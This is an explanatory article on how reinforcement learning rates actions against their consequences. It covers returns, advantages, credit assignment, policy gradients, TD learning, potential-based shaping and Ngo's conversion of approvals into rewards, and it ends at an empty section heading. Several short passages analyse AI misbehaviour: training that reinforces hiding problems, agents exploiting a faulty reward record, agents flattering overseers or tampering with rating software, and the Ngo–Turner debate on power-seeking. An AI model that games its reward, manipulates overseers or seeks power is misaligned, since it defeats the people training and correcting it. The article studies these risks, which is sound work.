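# Rating actions and rating their consequences in reinforcement learning

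## What a reinforcement learning objective adds up

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that actions followed by high rewards become more frequent. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play board and video games, robots that walk and, more recently, the language models behind chatbots.

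A reinforcement learning objective adds up rewards over time. The designer can attach these rewards to the action itself, to the situation that follows, or to a person's judgement of either. Similarly, a chess teacher can mark a pupil for playing sound moves or for winning, and the two marks will sometimes differ. Whether a later event counts towards the objective depends on what the designer rewards and how far ahead the sum reaches.

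### States, actions, rewards and values

Researchers usually describe the problem as a series of steps. At step t the system, which the field calls the agent, is in a state s_t: everything about the present situation that bears on what can happen next. The agent takes an action a_t, one of the options open to it in that state. The rule by which it chooses is the policy, written π, and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. In modern systems a neural network usually computes that probability. The world then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the training process issues a reward:

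r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

The reward is one number for one step, and it may depend on the state, on the action and on the state that comes next. The return adds these numbers up from a given step onward:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The return is the immediate reward plus all later rewards, each discounted according to how many steps away it is. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its value. Every reward counts in full if γ is 1, and only the immediate reward counts if γ is 0.

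The same action in the same state can lead to different returns by chance. Three further quantities therefore use averages (E stands for the expected, or average, value).

V^π(s) = E[G_t | s_t = s]

The state value is the average return from state s onward when the agent follows policy π.

Q^π(s, a) = E[G_t | s_t = s, a_t = a]

The action value is the average return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π after that.

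A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

The advantage is how much better or worse the action is than what the policy gets on average from that state.

An asterisk marks the same quantities under the best possible policy. V*(s) equals the highest Q* available in s, so the best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative advantage. All of these values are purely numerical. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that papers on training with human judgements also use "value" for moral principles, often without specifying the sense.

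The goal of training is a policy with the highest expected return. This objective ranks actions by Q, which includes the rewards of later states whenever γ is above 0. To that extent, the standard objective rates an action by its consequences.

### Sending an email at once or checking it first

Suppose that an agent has drafted an email and has two options. It may Send the email at once, which earns a reward of 0 now and then brings a reply worth +10 or −2 with equal chance. Or it may Check the email first, which costs 1 now, for the delay, and then brings a reply worth +8. The episode ends with the reply. With γ = 1 the two action values are:

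Q*(Send) = 0 + ½·10 + ½·(−2) = 4

Q*(Check) = −1 + 8 = 7

| Action | Reward now | Reply | Q* with γ = 1 | Advantage with γ = 1 | Q* with γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send | 0 | +10 or −2, equal chance | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| Check | −1 | +8 | 7 | 0 | −1 |

The state value V* is 7, the value of the better option. An agent that maximises the return will Check, although Checking has the lower immediate reward. The designer rewarded good replies and penalised delay, and the preference for Checking follows from the sum of these terms, without a separate reward for carefulness.

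With γ = 0, the replies don't count, so Send is worth 0, Check is worth −1, and the agent prefers Send. For any γ, Send is worth 4γ and Check is worth 8γ − 1, so the two are equal at γ = ¼. The agent chooses Send when γ is below ¼ and Check when it is above, even though the rewards and correspondents stay the same.

Even a sum that reaches far into the future can leave out things that matter. Suppose the designer gives +1 for Checking and nothing for replies. An agent with γ = 1 will also Check, but it would do so even if checking didn't improve the email, because no reward depends on the reply. A hasty email might also harm a third person who never writes back. If no reward depends on that harm, raising the discount factor will not add it to the sum, because the discount factor only changes how much weight is given to the rewards that the reward function assigns to later events.

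### Aftermath and consequence

Now suppose the agent Sends and the good reply arrives. The return for that run is 10, more than the 7 that Checking earns. Sending was still the worse choice, because the agent could not know which reply was coming, and Sending earns 3 points less than Checking on average. The aftermath of an action is everything that follows it in one actual run, whether or not the action caused it. Its consequence is the difference the action makes to what follows, compared with the other actions available. In this run, Sending has an aftermath of +10, but its consequence is an average loss of 3 points relative to Checking.

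An action value on its own does not isolate the consequence either. Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, illustrate this with an agent that chooses "up" or "down" at each step. Up earns 1, down earns 0, and both lead to the same next state. Take three such steps with γ = 1 and a policy that picks up half the time. At the first step, up has an action value of 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, and down has a value of 1. If training then changes the policy so that it always picks up at the later steps, the two values rise to 3 and 2, even though the first choice still affects only the first reward. They rise because an action value counts all later rewards, including those the action did not cause.

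But the gap between up and down is 1 in both cases. Rewards that would have come anyway add equally to both action values, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Pan and colleagues use this to interpret the advantage as a causal effect. They start from a standard definition in statistics: the effect of a treatment is the difference between its outcome and the outcome another treatment would have produced. Since an agent often has more than two actions, they compare each action with what the policy would normally do. This interpretation needs no further methods from causal inference because they assume the agent observes the full state, so no hidden factor can influence both the action and the outcome.

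Because of that choice, the advantage depends on the policy it is measured against. For an agent that flips a coin between Send and Check, the state value is 5.5, and the advantages are −1.5 for Send and +1.5 for Check. Measured against the best policy, they are −3 and 0. In both cases Check is 3 points better than Send, and that difference determines which action to take.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, go further and split up the return of a single run. Their first example is a lottery in which two people pick numbers and one wins. Both tickets had the same expected prize, so the winner won by luck. To handle longer sequences, they treat the randomness of the world as the moves of an imaginary second player called nature, and compute an advantage for its moves too. The return of any run then equals the average return from the starting state, plus the advantages of the agent's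 actions (skill), plus the advantages of nature's moves (luck), with later terms discounted in the usual way.

In the email example, the best policy has an average return of 7. Sending has an average return of 4, so its skill term is −3 whether the reply is good or bad. The luck term is 6 for a good reply and −6 for a bad one. The total return is therefore 7 − 3 + 6 = 10 for the lucky Send, 7 − 3 − 6 = −2 for the unlucky Send, and 7 + 0 + 0 = 7 for Checking.

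A training algorithm is given runs without this breakdown, and it has to work out which earlier actions deserve the credit or blame for a later reward, a task known as credit assignment. There is no settled measure of how much an action contributed, and *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the mathematical quantification of an action's influence first among the problems it covers. In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) observe that simple policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, credit an action with whatever rewards come after it. In their example, a girl named Alice plays soccer badly, but her team wins because an unfamiliar teammate, Megan, is very good. A simple policy gradient method would make everything Alice did in that match more likely. The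 errors average out over many matches, so the method is correct in expectation, but it may need a great deal of experience. Similarly, training on the one run with the lucky Send can reinforce a bad habit, which only the −2 replies on other days will correct.

Averages also don't show how much an action helped or hurt in a particular run. Mesnard and colleagues distinguish an action value, which concerns what would happen if the agent took an action, from what would have happened in a run that has already taken place. In a run where the reply to Send was going to be good, Sending earned 10 points and Checking would have earned 7, so Sending gained 3. In a run where the reply was going to be bad, Sending earned 9 points less than Checking would have. The advantage is the average of +3 and −9, which is −3, and those two figures can't be recovered from the advantage alone.

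In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) regard this as a shortcoming. In their test case, the agent's first action selects one of two branches. The last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0 on the "skill" branch, while a coin flip determines it on the "luck" branch. If the agent acts at random, the average reward is ½ on both branches, so the first action has zero advantage whichever branch it selects. Li and colleagues argue that a first action that led to an earned reward deserves more credit than one that led to a lucky reward. Their method compares the run with simulated versions in which some of the actions are different, and divides the resulting differences among the actions. Of the methods they tried, only theirs gave more credit to the first action that led to an earned reward.

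How much this counts against the advantage depends on what credit is for. The paper judges the advantage by its own criteria for good credit, which are criteria for explaining a past run. The advantage works well enough for choosing an action once the policy is good. An agent that plays the skill branch correctly earns 1 there and ½ on the luck branch, and the advantage of the first action then reflects that gap. Li and colleagues report faster learning with their finer-grained credit on small test problems where rewards are late or noisy. But their method redistributes the rewards without changing the best policy, so the dispute is about how to learn the ranking of actions, and the objective ranks them by the average in either case.

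### Rewards that come from people

The rewards in the email example are given, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write the reward down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. Their solution is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People watch pairs of one- or two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and say which clip they prefer. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, to assign rewards whose sum over each clip predicts those choices. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to maximise the predicted reward, while new comparisons continue to update the reward model. The team used about an hour of human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In the best-known version for language models, described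 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the reward model scores a whole written reply and the episode ends there. In each version the policy trains on the reward model's predictions of what people prefer, which Lambert calls a proxy reward.

When the reward comes from a person, the phrase "actions versus consequences" covers at least four differences. The first is what the reward depends on, since a designer can reward the email agent for the act of Checking or for the reply that comes back. The second is who works out the long-term effects. The learning algorithm can add up later rewards, or an overseer can forecast them and immediately rate Send at 4 and Check at 7. The third is timing, since a person can rate the decision to Send before any reply has arrived or after reading it. The fourth is what a human preference measures, which is unclear.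 According to *SP3O* (2026), most work in the area assumes that a person who picks one clip over another is judging only the rewards within each clip, but the person may also be judging the prospects at the end of each clip.

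## How later states enter the training signal

Reinforcement learning arguably already rates actions by their consequences. The objective is the expected return, which includes rewards at later steps. Those rewards depend on later states, and the agent's earlier actions affect how likely it is to reach those states. Training therefore makes an action more or less common depending on what follows it, even if the designer assigns rewards only to states.

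The first premise is the designer's choice. The others depend on the task. If two actions lead to the same next state, as up and down did, later rewards don't help choose between them. The conclusion also needs a mechanism, because experience isn't labeled to show which action led to which state. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy after the rewards arrive, while temporal-difference methods pass predictions of reward backward from state to state. Many algorithms combine the two.

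### Multiplying each action by the rewards after it

Write θ for the adjustable numbers in the policy network and J(θ) for the expected return from the start of an episode. The gradient ∇J(θ) is the direction in which a small change to θ raises J fastest. Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, derives it by taking the rewards one at a time, and the same steps work with a discount factor:

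J(θ) = E[r_0] + γ·E[r_1] + γ²·E[r_2] + …

The reward at step k depends only on the run up to that point. The probability of that much of the run is a product of the chance of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action so far, and the world's probability for each new state so far. A rule from calculus, ∇P = P·∇log P, turns the product into a sum of logarithms. Changing θ has no effect on the starting state or on how the world responds to a given action, so those terms have a gradient of zero and only the policy's terms remain:

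∇E[r_k] = E[r_k · (∇log π(a_0|s_0) + … + ∇log π(a_k|s_k))]

Each ∇log π(a|s) is the change to θ that makes action a more likely in state s. The reward at step k therefore reinforces every action up to step k, including actions whose only link to it is that they helped to bring about the state in which it arrived. The algorithm needs no model of the world for this, because it can let the agent act and average over the runs that result. Adding up all the rewards and collecting the terms that belong to each action gives the policy gradient:

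∇J(θ) = Σ_t E[∇log π(a_t|s_t) · γᵗ · G_t]

The multiplier G_t is the return from step t onward, often called the reward-to-go. The factor γᵗ appears because J discounts from the first step, and it equals 1 when γ = 1. If γ = 1 and the only reward comes at the end, as when a grader marks just the final answer to a problem, every action in the run gets the same multiplier.

Many courses start by using the return of the whole run as the multiplier for every action, then delete the rewards that came before that action. OpenAI's tutorial *Part 3* gives the intuition: "Agents should really only reinforce actions on the basis of their consequences." Siboni explains the deletion using the fact that probabilities add up to 1. If training makes one action more likely, it must make others less likely, so ∇log π(a|s) averages to zero over the policy's own choices. An earlier reward is already fixed when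 the agent chooses, so multiplying by it leaves the average at zero.

Suppose the email agent chooses Send with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is a single number. At θ = 0, it is equally likely to choose Send or Check, and ∇log π is +½ for Send and −½ for Check. Now suppose the agent earned a bonus of 100 before it opened the draft. If the bonus stays in the multiplier, it contributes +50 to the gradient whenever the agent Sends and −50 whenever it Checks. These contributions cancel on average, but rarely cancel exactly in a small batch of runs. OpenAI drops such terms on the grounds that they only add noise.

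Later rewards don't cancel in this way. OpenAI's *Extra Material* illustrates the difference with a person who chooses each morning, with equal chance, between jogging and going to work early. Knowing what happened the day before doesn't change the one-half chance of a jog, but knowing that the person arrived at work early rules it out. Similarly, a +8 reply gives information about whether the agent Checked.

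The multiplier in the formula is a return, which counts rewards that came after the action whether or not the action caused them. The action's effect can be identified only by averaging many such returns into action values and comparing those values.

### Passing value estimates backward

Whole returns are only available when an episode ends. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, updates after every step by comparing successive predictions. The simplest version keeps an estimate V of each state's value and changes it by a fraction α of the error:

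V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + α·δ_t, where δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the rule with a driver predicting the time left on the way home. On leaving the highway, the driver expects 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later the car is behind a slow truck and the driver expects another 10, so the error is 10 + 10 − 15 = 5. The next prediction is 3 minutes short and the last one is exact. The errors of 5, 3 and 0 add up to 8, the difference between the 15 minutes predicted at the exit and the 23 that the rest of the drive took. In general, the return minus the estimate equals the discounted sum of the TD errors, provided the estimates don't change during the episode. TD learning therefore works towards the same quantity as learning from whole returns, but one step at a time.

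Suppose that when the email agent chooses Sending, it reaches a state where an unchecked email has been sent, and when it chooses Checking, it reaches a state where a checked email has been sent. After many replies, the values of these two states settle near 4 and 8. With γ = 1, Sending is then worth 0 + 4 = 4 and Checking is worth −1 + 8 = 7. These are the correct action values, and the algorithm can use them before the current reply arrives. Q-learning applies the same idea directly to actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes how it moves Q(s, a) towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

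However, a value estimate can only pass back information that the state records. Suppose the state is recorded as "waiting for a reply", whether or not anyone checked the email. If the agent Sends half the time and Checks half the time, it values this state at ½·4 + ½·8 = 6. Sending then appears to be worth 6 and Checking −1 + 6 = 5, so one-step TD learning favours the worse action. As the agent Sends more often, the value of waiting falls towards 4, but Sending stays 1 point ahead. Whole returns would still average 4 for Sending and 7 for Checking.

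The estimates can also drift away from the rewards entirely. Murphy describes a known example with seven states in which every reward is 0, so every true value is 0, yet the estimates grow without limit. This can happen when an algorithm learns from its own predictions, approximates them with shared parameters, and trains on actions from a different policy. Engineers have partial remedies, such as computing the targets with an older, frozen copy of the network. The argument from later rewards to later states describes what the algorithm should estimate, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the method used.

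### What one lucky run does

*Hindsight-DICE* (2023) points out that credit often has to come from a single sampled run, although ideally it would account for the other ways the run could have gone. If the coin-flipping email agent Sends and happens to get the good reply, the multiplier is 10 and the update to θ is ½·10 = +5, before scaling by the step size. With a step size of 0.1, this raises the probability of Send from 50 to 62 per cent, even though Send is the worse action.

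The standard correction subtracts a baseline from the return. Because ∇log π averages to zero, any baseline that depends only on the state leaves the average update unchanged. The usual baseline is the state value, here 5.5, which makes the multiplier an estimate of the advantage. The multiplier can also be the TD error. In the table, a positive update makes Send more likely and a negative one makes Check more likely. The last column assumes that the agent has already learned the correct state values, with separate states for checked and unchecked emails.

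| Run | Chance | Return | Update from the return | Update with baseline 5.5 | Update from the TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send, good reply | ¼ | 10 | +5 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| Send, bad reply | ¼ | −2 | −1 | −3.75 | −0.75 |
| Check | ½ | 7 | −3.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Average | | | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

All three methods push towards Check by the same amount on average. The baseline reduces the variance of the updates from about 12 to 4.5, so the agent needs fewer runs to find the right direction, but a lucky Send still reinforces Sending. The TD error avoids this if the value estimates are good, because it credits Sending with the estimated average reply to an unchecked email rather than the actual reply. If the agent has seen only one reply to an unchecked email and it was worth +10, the estimate reflects that lucky reply and the TD error also reinforces Sending.

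The effect of early luck can also last, because averaging corrects for luck only if the agent keeps trying the alternatives. If a series of good replies raises the probability of Send to 99 per cent, the agent rarely tries Check, and the average update towards Check shrinks from 0.75 to about 0.03.

Luck also distorts Q-learning because the algorithm takes the maximum of several noisy estimates. In Murphy's example, going right earns 0 and ends the episode. Going left also earns 0 but leads to many actions whose random rewards average −0.1. Going left is worse, but some of those actions will have looked good by chance, and the algorithm passes the highest estimate back to the value of going left. A common remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to pick the action and the other to value it.

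Some methods use information that arrives after the action. Alice, the soccer player, won because of her teammate Megan, but an ordinary baseline would still give Alice's actions full credit for the win. The reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and Megan's ability is not known beforehand, so the baseline is about 0. Mesnard and colleagues propose a baseline that takes Megan's skill into account in hindsight. This baseline would be close to 1, so Alice's actions would get almost no credit. The baseline can include Megan's skill because Alice's play did not affect it. If it included something Alice did affect, such as the half-time score, it could subtract part of her own contribution.

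*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) estimates an action's contribution by dividing the probability that the agent took the action, given that the run later reached a certain state, by the policy's ordinary probability of taking it. This ratio multiplies the reward that comes with the later state. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) describes this ratio as a measure of relevance. Suppose every email run later passes through a state where the agent receives +1, whichever choice it made. The ratio for that state is 1, so the reward does not affect the advantage. The +8 reply comes only after Checking. For a coin-flipping agent, the ratio for Check is therefore 1 ÷ ½ = 2, and since half of all runs bring that reply, Checking is worth −1 + ½·2·8 = 7.

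But the +10 reply comes only after Send, so its ratio for Send is also 2. A lucky reply therefore still counts in favour of Send. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that hindsight methods only partly separate skill from luck. The algorithm also has to learn the hindsight probabilities from experience, which introduces estimation errors.

### Effects that never reach the sum

Better credit assignment can only recover consequences that the return includes. Suppose a client takes offence at a hasty email, replies politely and cancels a contract a month later. If the episode ends with the reply, the cancellation doesn't affect that run's return. It may lower the rewards in next month's episodes, but the algorithm will attribute the loss to the actions in those episodes. A value estimate for the last recorded state can replace the rewards that come after a recording stops, but only if other runs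 have continued long enough to include such rewards.

Discounting can have almost the same effect inside an episode. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 100 counts as about 37 if it comes 100 steps later, and as about 0.004 if it comes 1,000 steps later. An agent that maximises the return would accept the loss 1,000 steps away for an immediate gain of 0.01.

An effect that no reward depends on, such as harm to a third person who never writes back, does not change the return at any discount factor. A poor measure can also reward the wrong consequence. If the reward measures how pleased the correspondent sounds, an email that hides a problem may receive a higher reward than one that admits it, and training will then reinforce hiding problems.

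If γ = 0, or if each episode has only one step, no reward from a later step enters the training signal. RLHF for language models usually sets γ to 1, as Lambert notes, but when it trains on single replies, there are no later turns to reward.

However, whether consequences count depends on where the designer ends a step as well as on the discount factor. The reward R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) can depend on the next state, so a designer can treat the email and its reply as one step and give the reward only when the reply arrives. Sending then earns an immediate reward of 10 or −2, Checking earns an immediate reward of 7, and an agent with γ = 0 will learn to Check.

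### What the reward scores and what the system aims at

How training scores actions does not establish what the trained system is trying to do, if it is trying to do anything. In the policy gradient, the reward multiplies a change to the network's parameters. The network need not receive the reward as an input, predict it or represent it in any way.

Three trained email agents could all choose Check for different reasons. One checks every email out of habit. Another predicts how correspondents will reply and picks the option with the better prospects. A third predicts the number that the training process will record for each option and picks the option with the higher number. All three earn 7 per email, so the reward does not determine which one emerges from training. That depends on other things, such as what the network learns most easily.

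The three agents behave differently when conditions change. Suppose unchecked emails start to get a reply worth +8 every time. The habitual agent continues to Check and loses 1 point per email, while the other two will Send if they know of the change. Suppose instead that a software fault records 100 for every Send, whatever the reply. An agent that predicts the recorded number and knows of the fault will Send, while the one that cares only about replies will continue to Check. If training continues with the fault in place, it will push all three towards Sending whenever they try it, including any agent that never considered the reward.

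Policy gradient software minimises a "loss", but OpenAI warns that this loss does not measure performance. Its gradient is correct only for the current policy, on runs collected with that policy. If a programmer keeps minimising the loss on one batch of runs, it may keep falling while the agent gets worse.

Some alignment researchers therefore object to calling the reward an objective. Others reply that training selects for high return, whatever the trained network computes. That is true, but it does not show that the network has return as its goal. Systems that plan with an explicit reward function come closest to aiming at reward, since they compute expected reward and choose the action that maximises it. A Q-learning agent is an intermediate case. It picks the action with the highest estimated return, but the estimate comes from past training, and the agent will follow it even where it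 no longer matches the rewards.

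## Rewriting ratings of actions as rewards for outcomes

An overseer who gives the action Check 7 points and the action Send 4 is rating actions, while a designer who gives 10 points for a good reply is rating an outcome. In theory, a designer can often convert one kind of rating into the other without changing which policy is best. How much this proves depends on what counts as a state and what matters besides the best policy.

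### Three forms of reward

Besides the reward R(s, a, s′), researchers use two narrower forms: R(s, a), which ignores the next state, and R(s), which depends only on a state. They call all three Markov rewards because earlier history affects them only through what the state records. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses the broadest form and notes that the choice affects what one can learn about a reward from behaviour.

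Averaging turns the broadest form into R(s, a). If P(s′|s, a) is the chance of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s, the averaged reward is

R̄(s, a) = Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, a) · R(s, a, s′)

Action values already average over next states, so replacing R with its average, R̄, doesn't change them. When the email and its reply form a single step, Send earns 10 or −2 with equal chance. The designer could instead give 4 points for every Send, whatever the reply. Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions have the same Q* if and only if their averages over next states match for every state and action.

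The fixed 4 points remove the luck from individual runs, which makes learning easier, but they stay the same when the odds change. If unchecked emails start to get a reply worth +8 every time, an agent that earns points for replies will learn to Send, but an agent that earns 4 points for Sending and 7 for Checking will continue to Check, however long it trains, until someone works out the new average.

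A designer can turn R(s, a) into R(s) by adding the previous state and action to each state's description. The reward R(s, a) is then given in the state that records s and a. It may arrive one step later than before, which multiplies every return by γ. This does not change the ranking of policies unless γ is 0, in which case the delayed reward adds nothing to the return.

One-step TD learning already needed a state that records whether the agent checked the email. If states record this, a designer can give a point either for Checking or for reaching the state "a checked email is awaiting a reply". Formally, the first rewards an action and the second rewards an outcome, but both train the same behaviour. The formal distinction therefore depends on how the designer describes states. A designer who wants a firmer distinction has to specify which facts count as outcomes, for example only what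 correspondents do.

Moral philosophers make a similar move, which they call consequentializing. Consequentialism holds that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Other theories hold that some acts, such as breaking a promise, are wrong even when they lead to good results. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) quotes James Dreier's recipe for restating such theories, which is to count whatever features of an act the theory considers relevant as part of the outcome, so that a broken promise is itself a bad consequence. Douglas Portmore's general procedure, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, is to rank the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. If this always works, consequentialism and its rivals may differ only in notation. Brown objects that it doesn't always work.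 He takes consequentialism to mean that everyone should maximise one shared ranking of outcomes, and some theories don't fit any such ranking. Some give different people different aims, for example by forbidding me to kill one person even to stop you from killing two. Others allow dilemmas in which every option is wrong, or let a wrong act become right when the alternatives change, even though the better option is still available.

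### Turning approval into reward

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo applied a conversion of this kind to myopic training, in which each action is reinforced only by the rating given at its own step. The rating is an approval M(s, a), which the overseer intends to include the action's long-term worth. Ngo pointed out that every approval function is the optimal action value of the reward

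R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ·max_{a′} M(s′, a′)

The last term is the highest approval available in the next state, discounted by one step. An agent that maximises the sum of these rewards has the same best policy as one that picks the action with the highest approval at each step.

The proof uses the Bellman equation, which relates the optimal action values of successive states:

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ·max_{a′} Q*(s′, a′)]

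The right-hand side is the target of Q-learning, averaged over next states. Now replace Q* on the right with M, and R with Ngo's reward:

E[M(s, a) − γ·max_{a′} M(s′, a′) + γ·max_{a′} M(s′, a′)] = M(s, a)

The last two terms inside the brackets cancel, so M satisfies the equation. With finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, the equation has only one solution, so M is Q*. The same holds for γ = 1 if every episode ends and M is set to 0 after the end.

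In the email example, with γ = 1, the overseer rates Send 4 and Check 7. Once the email has been sent, the agent can only Wait, which the overseer rates 4 if the email was unchecked and 8 if it was checked.

| State | Action | Approval | Best approval in next state | Recovered reward | Original reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft open | Send | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Draft open | Check | 7 | 8 | −1 | −1 |
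| Unchecked email sent | Wait | 4 | 0 | 4 | +10 or −2 |
| Checked email sent | Wait | 8 | 0 | 8 | +8 |

The formula recovers the rewards for Sending and Checking exactly. For the reply to an unchecked email, it gives 4 instead of +10 or −2. The approvals contain only the average of those two rewards, so nobody can recover the two rewards from them.

The subtraction is necessary because adding up approvals can change the best policy. Suppose a client asks a question, and the overseer rates a clear answer at 2 and a vague one at 1. The clear answer ends the exchange, but the vague one leads to a follow-up question, and the overseer rates a thorough answer to that question at 5. A myopic agent gives the clear answer, while an agent that adds up approvals with γ = 1 gives the vague one, because 1 + 5 is more than 2. With Ngo's reward, the vague answer earns 1 − 5 = −4 and the thorough one then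 earns 5. The total of 1 is less than the 2 earned by the clear answer, so the agent gives the clear answer.

The terms in the proof cancel for each next state separately, so the formula doesn't use the transition probabilities P(s′|s, a). M is therefore the optimal action value of this reward whatever those probabilities are, even though the reward depends on the next state. If unchecked emails start to get better replies, the recovered reward will still favour Checking until the overseer revises the approvals. In Pan and Schölkopf's division of a return into skill and luck, the luck term is always 0 here, because the formula subtracts whatever a better next state adds to the agent's prospects.

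### Approval and reward shaping

Ngo's formula is closely related to reward shaping, in which engineers add rewards to help an agent learn faster. Careless additions can change what the agent learns. If the designer gives the email agent a point each time it opens the spellchecker, the agent can earn points indefinitely by opening and closing it without sending the email.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that lack a particular form. The safe form uses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state, and adds

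γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. With γ = 1, a potential of 1 for the state in which the spellchecker is open and 0 for the others gives +1 for opening it and −1 for leaving it. Opening and closing it then earns nothing. In general, the potential that the agent gains on entering a state is subtracted when it leaves, and over a whole run everything cancels except −Φ of the starting state. Every action available in a state s therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s), and the best action remains the best. Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change is safe unless one knows more about the environment.

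To see the connection, write V_M(s) for the highest approval available in state s. Ngo's reward then splits into two parts:

R(s, a, s′) = [M(s, a) − V_M(s)] + [V_M(s) − γ·V_M(s′)]

The second bracket is a shaping term with the potential Φ(s) = −V_M(s), so a designer can drop it without changing the best policy. The first bracket is the advantage. In the email example, Checking earns 0, Sending earns −3 and Waiting earns 0. An agent that maximises the sum of these numbers will Check at any discount factor, because always taking the top-rated action avoids every loss.

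The next state appears only in the second bracket, so the only part of Ngo's reward that depends on the outcome makes no difference to the best policy. The rest is a rating of actions.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the optimal advantages determine a reward function only up to potential shaping and changes that preserve its average over next states. So someone who knows how much worse each action is than the best one can't tell whether the designer rewarded the action or the state it led to. The same ambiguity affects models that assume people's preferences between behaviours reflect advantages.

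### What the conversion does not preserve

Two rewards with the same best policy can differ greatly in how hard they are to learn from. Converting approvals into rewards makes the algorithm repeat the credit assignment that the overseer has already done. Suppose a learner starts with every action value at 0 and replaces its estimate completely after each try. If it trains myopically on the approvals, it needs to try each option only once to learn that Checking is worth 7 and Sending 4. If it trains on the recovered rewards, its first estimates are −1 for Checking and 0 for Sending, so it prefers the worse action. To correct these estimates, it has to learn that the two waiting states are worth 4 and 8, and then try Sending and Checking again.

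A designer could avoid the delay by starting the learner with good value estimates. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner receiving potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial action values include the potential. With potentials of 7 for the open draft, 4 for the unchecked email and 8 for the checked one, the shaped reward is 0 + 4 − 7 = −3 for Sending and −1 + 8 − 7 = 0 for Checking. These rewards equal the advantages, and the learner gets them at once. But the designer first has to forecast the values of the waiting states, as the overseer did when approving actions. Otherwise, the learning algorithm has to estimate them.

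The formula can also be impractical to compute, because it uses the highest approval available in the next state. That is easy to find when the only options are Send and Check, but not when the next action is to write an email, because there are far more possible emails than anyone could rate.

An error in the approvals has a different effect from an error in the rewards computed from them. Suppose an error adds 100 points to the approval of one action in one state. A myopic agent will take that action whenever it is in that state, but it has no reason to go there. If the designer converts the faulty approvals with Ngo's formula, the agent still has no reason to go there, because the formula subtracts the inflated approval from the reward for entering the state. If the error is instead added to the reward after the conversion, nothing offsets it, and an agent that adds up rewards will go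 out of its way to reach the state.

The proof also treats M as a fixed table that the agent cannot influence. If the agent can raise a later rating by flattering the overseer or interfering with the software, the extra points have the same effect as an error in the reward. An agent that adds up rewards has a reason to work towards those points over many steps, while a myopic agent benefits only from raising the rating of its present action. It is disputed whether this makes approval safer in practice, because an overseer who forecasts well may also be open to manipulation.

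The conversion fails if the reward may depend only on states and the states don't record actions. In the example of the agent that chooses up or down, both actions lead to the same next state, so any reward for states gives them the same value, even if the overseer approves of up and disapproves of down. The conversion can also fail when an action has a random outcome. Suppose an agent has one appointment to offer and can give it to Ann, give it to Ben or toss a coin. The overseer approves most of the coin toss, because it is fair. If rewards depend only on who gets the appointment, the value of tossing the coin is the average of the other two values, so it can't be higher than both. A reward of the form R(s, a) can give a point for tossing the coin.

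Ngo used the equivalence to argue that myopic training does not in itself rule out dangerous long-term plans. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that even when the equivalence holds, the same reasoning would apply to random ratings. If every action in every state is given a random rating between 0 and 1, the formula turns these ratings into a reward just as it does an overseer's, so an agent that follows them is also maximising some reward. Researchers worry that agents pursuing many different rewards would all try to gain power, because power helps with most goals. If maximising some reward were enough reason to expect this, we should expect agents following random ratings to try to gain power too, and there is no reason to think they would.

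A powerful position usually offers more options, and the best of many options is likely to have a high value, so an agent with an ordinary reward function has a reason to seek such positions. Ngo's formula removes this reason by subtracting the value of the best option from the reward for reaching a position. The resulting rewards are therefore far from typical, and what is true of most reward functions need not apply to them.

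Turner's objection counts against drawing conclusions from the equivalence alone. Ngo also makes a narrower argument, which assumes that the approvals are the correct action values for a reward people actually want the agent to pursue. An agent then does well under either kind of training if it can work out which actions have the highest values, and planning ahead may help it do so. Ngo expects useful approvals to be of this sort, because an overseer can only train a capable agent by rating actions according to their effects. This is a claim about how overseers form their approvals, which Turner says any argument of this kind must include.

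### Behaviours that no Markov reward expresses

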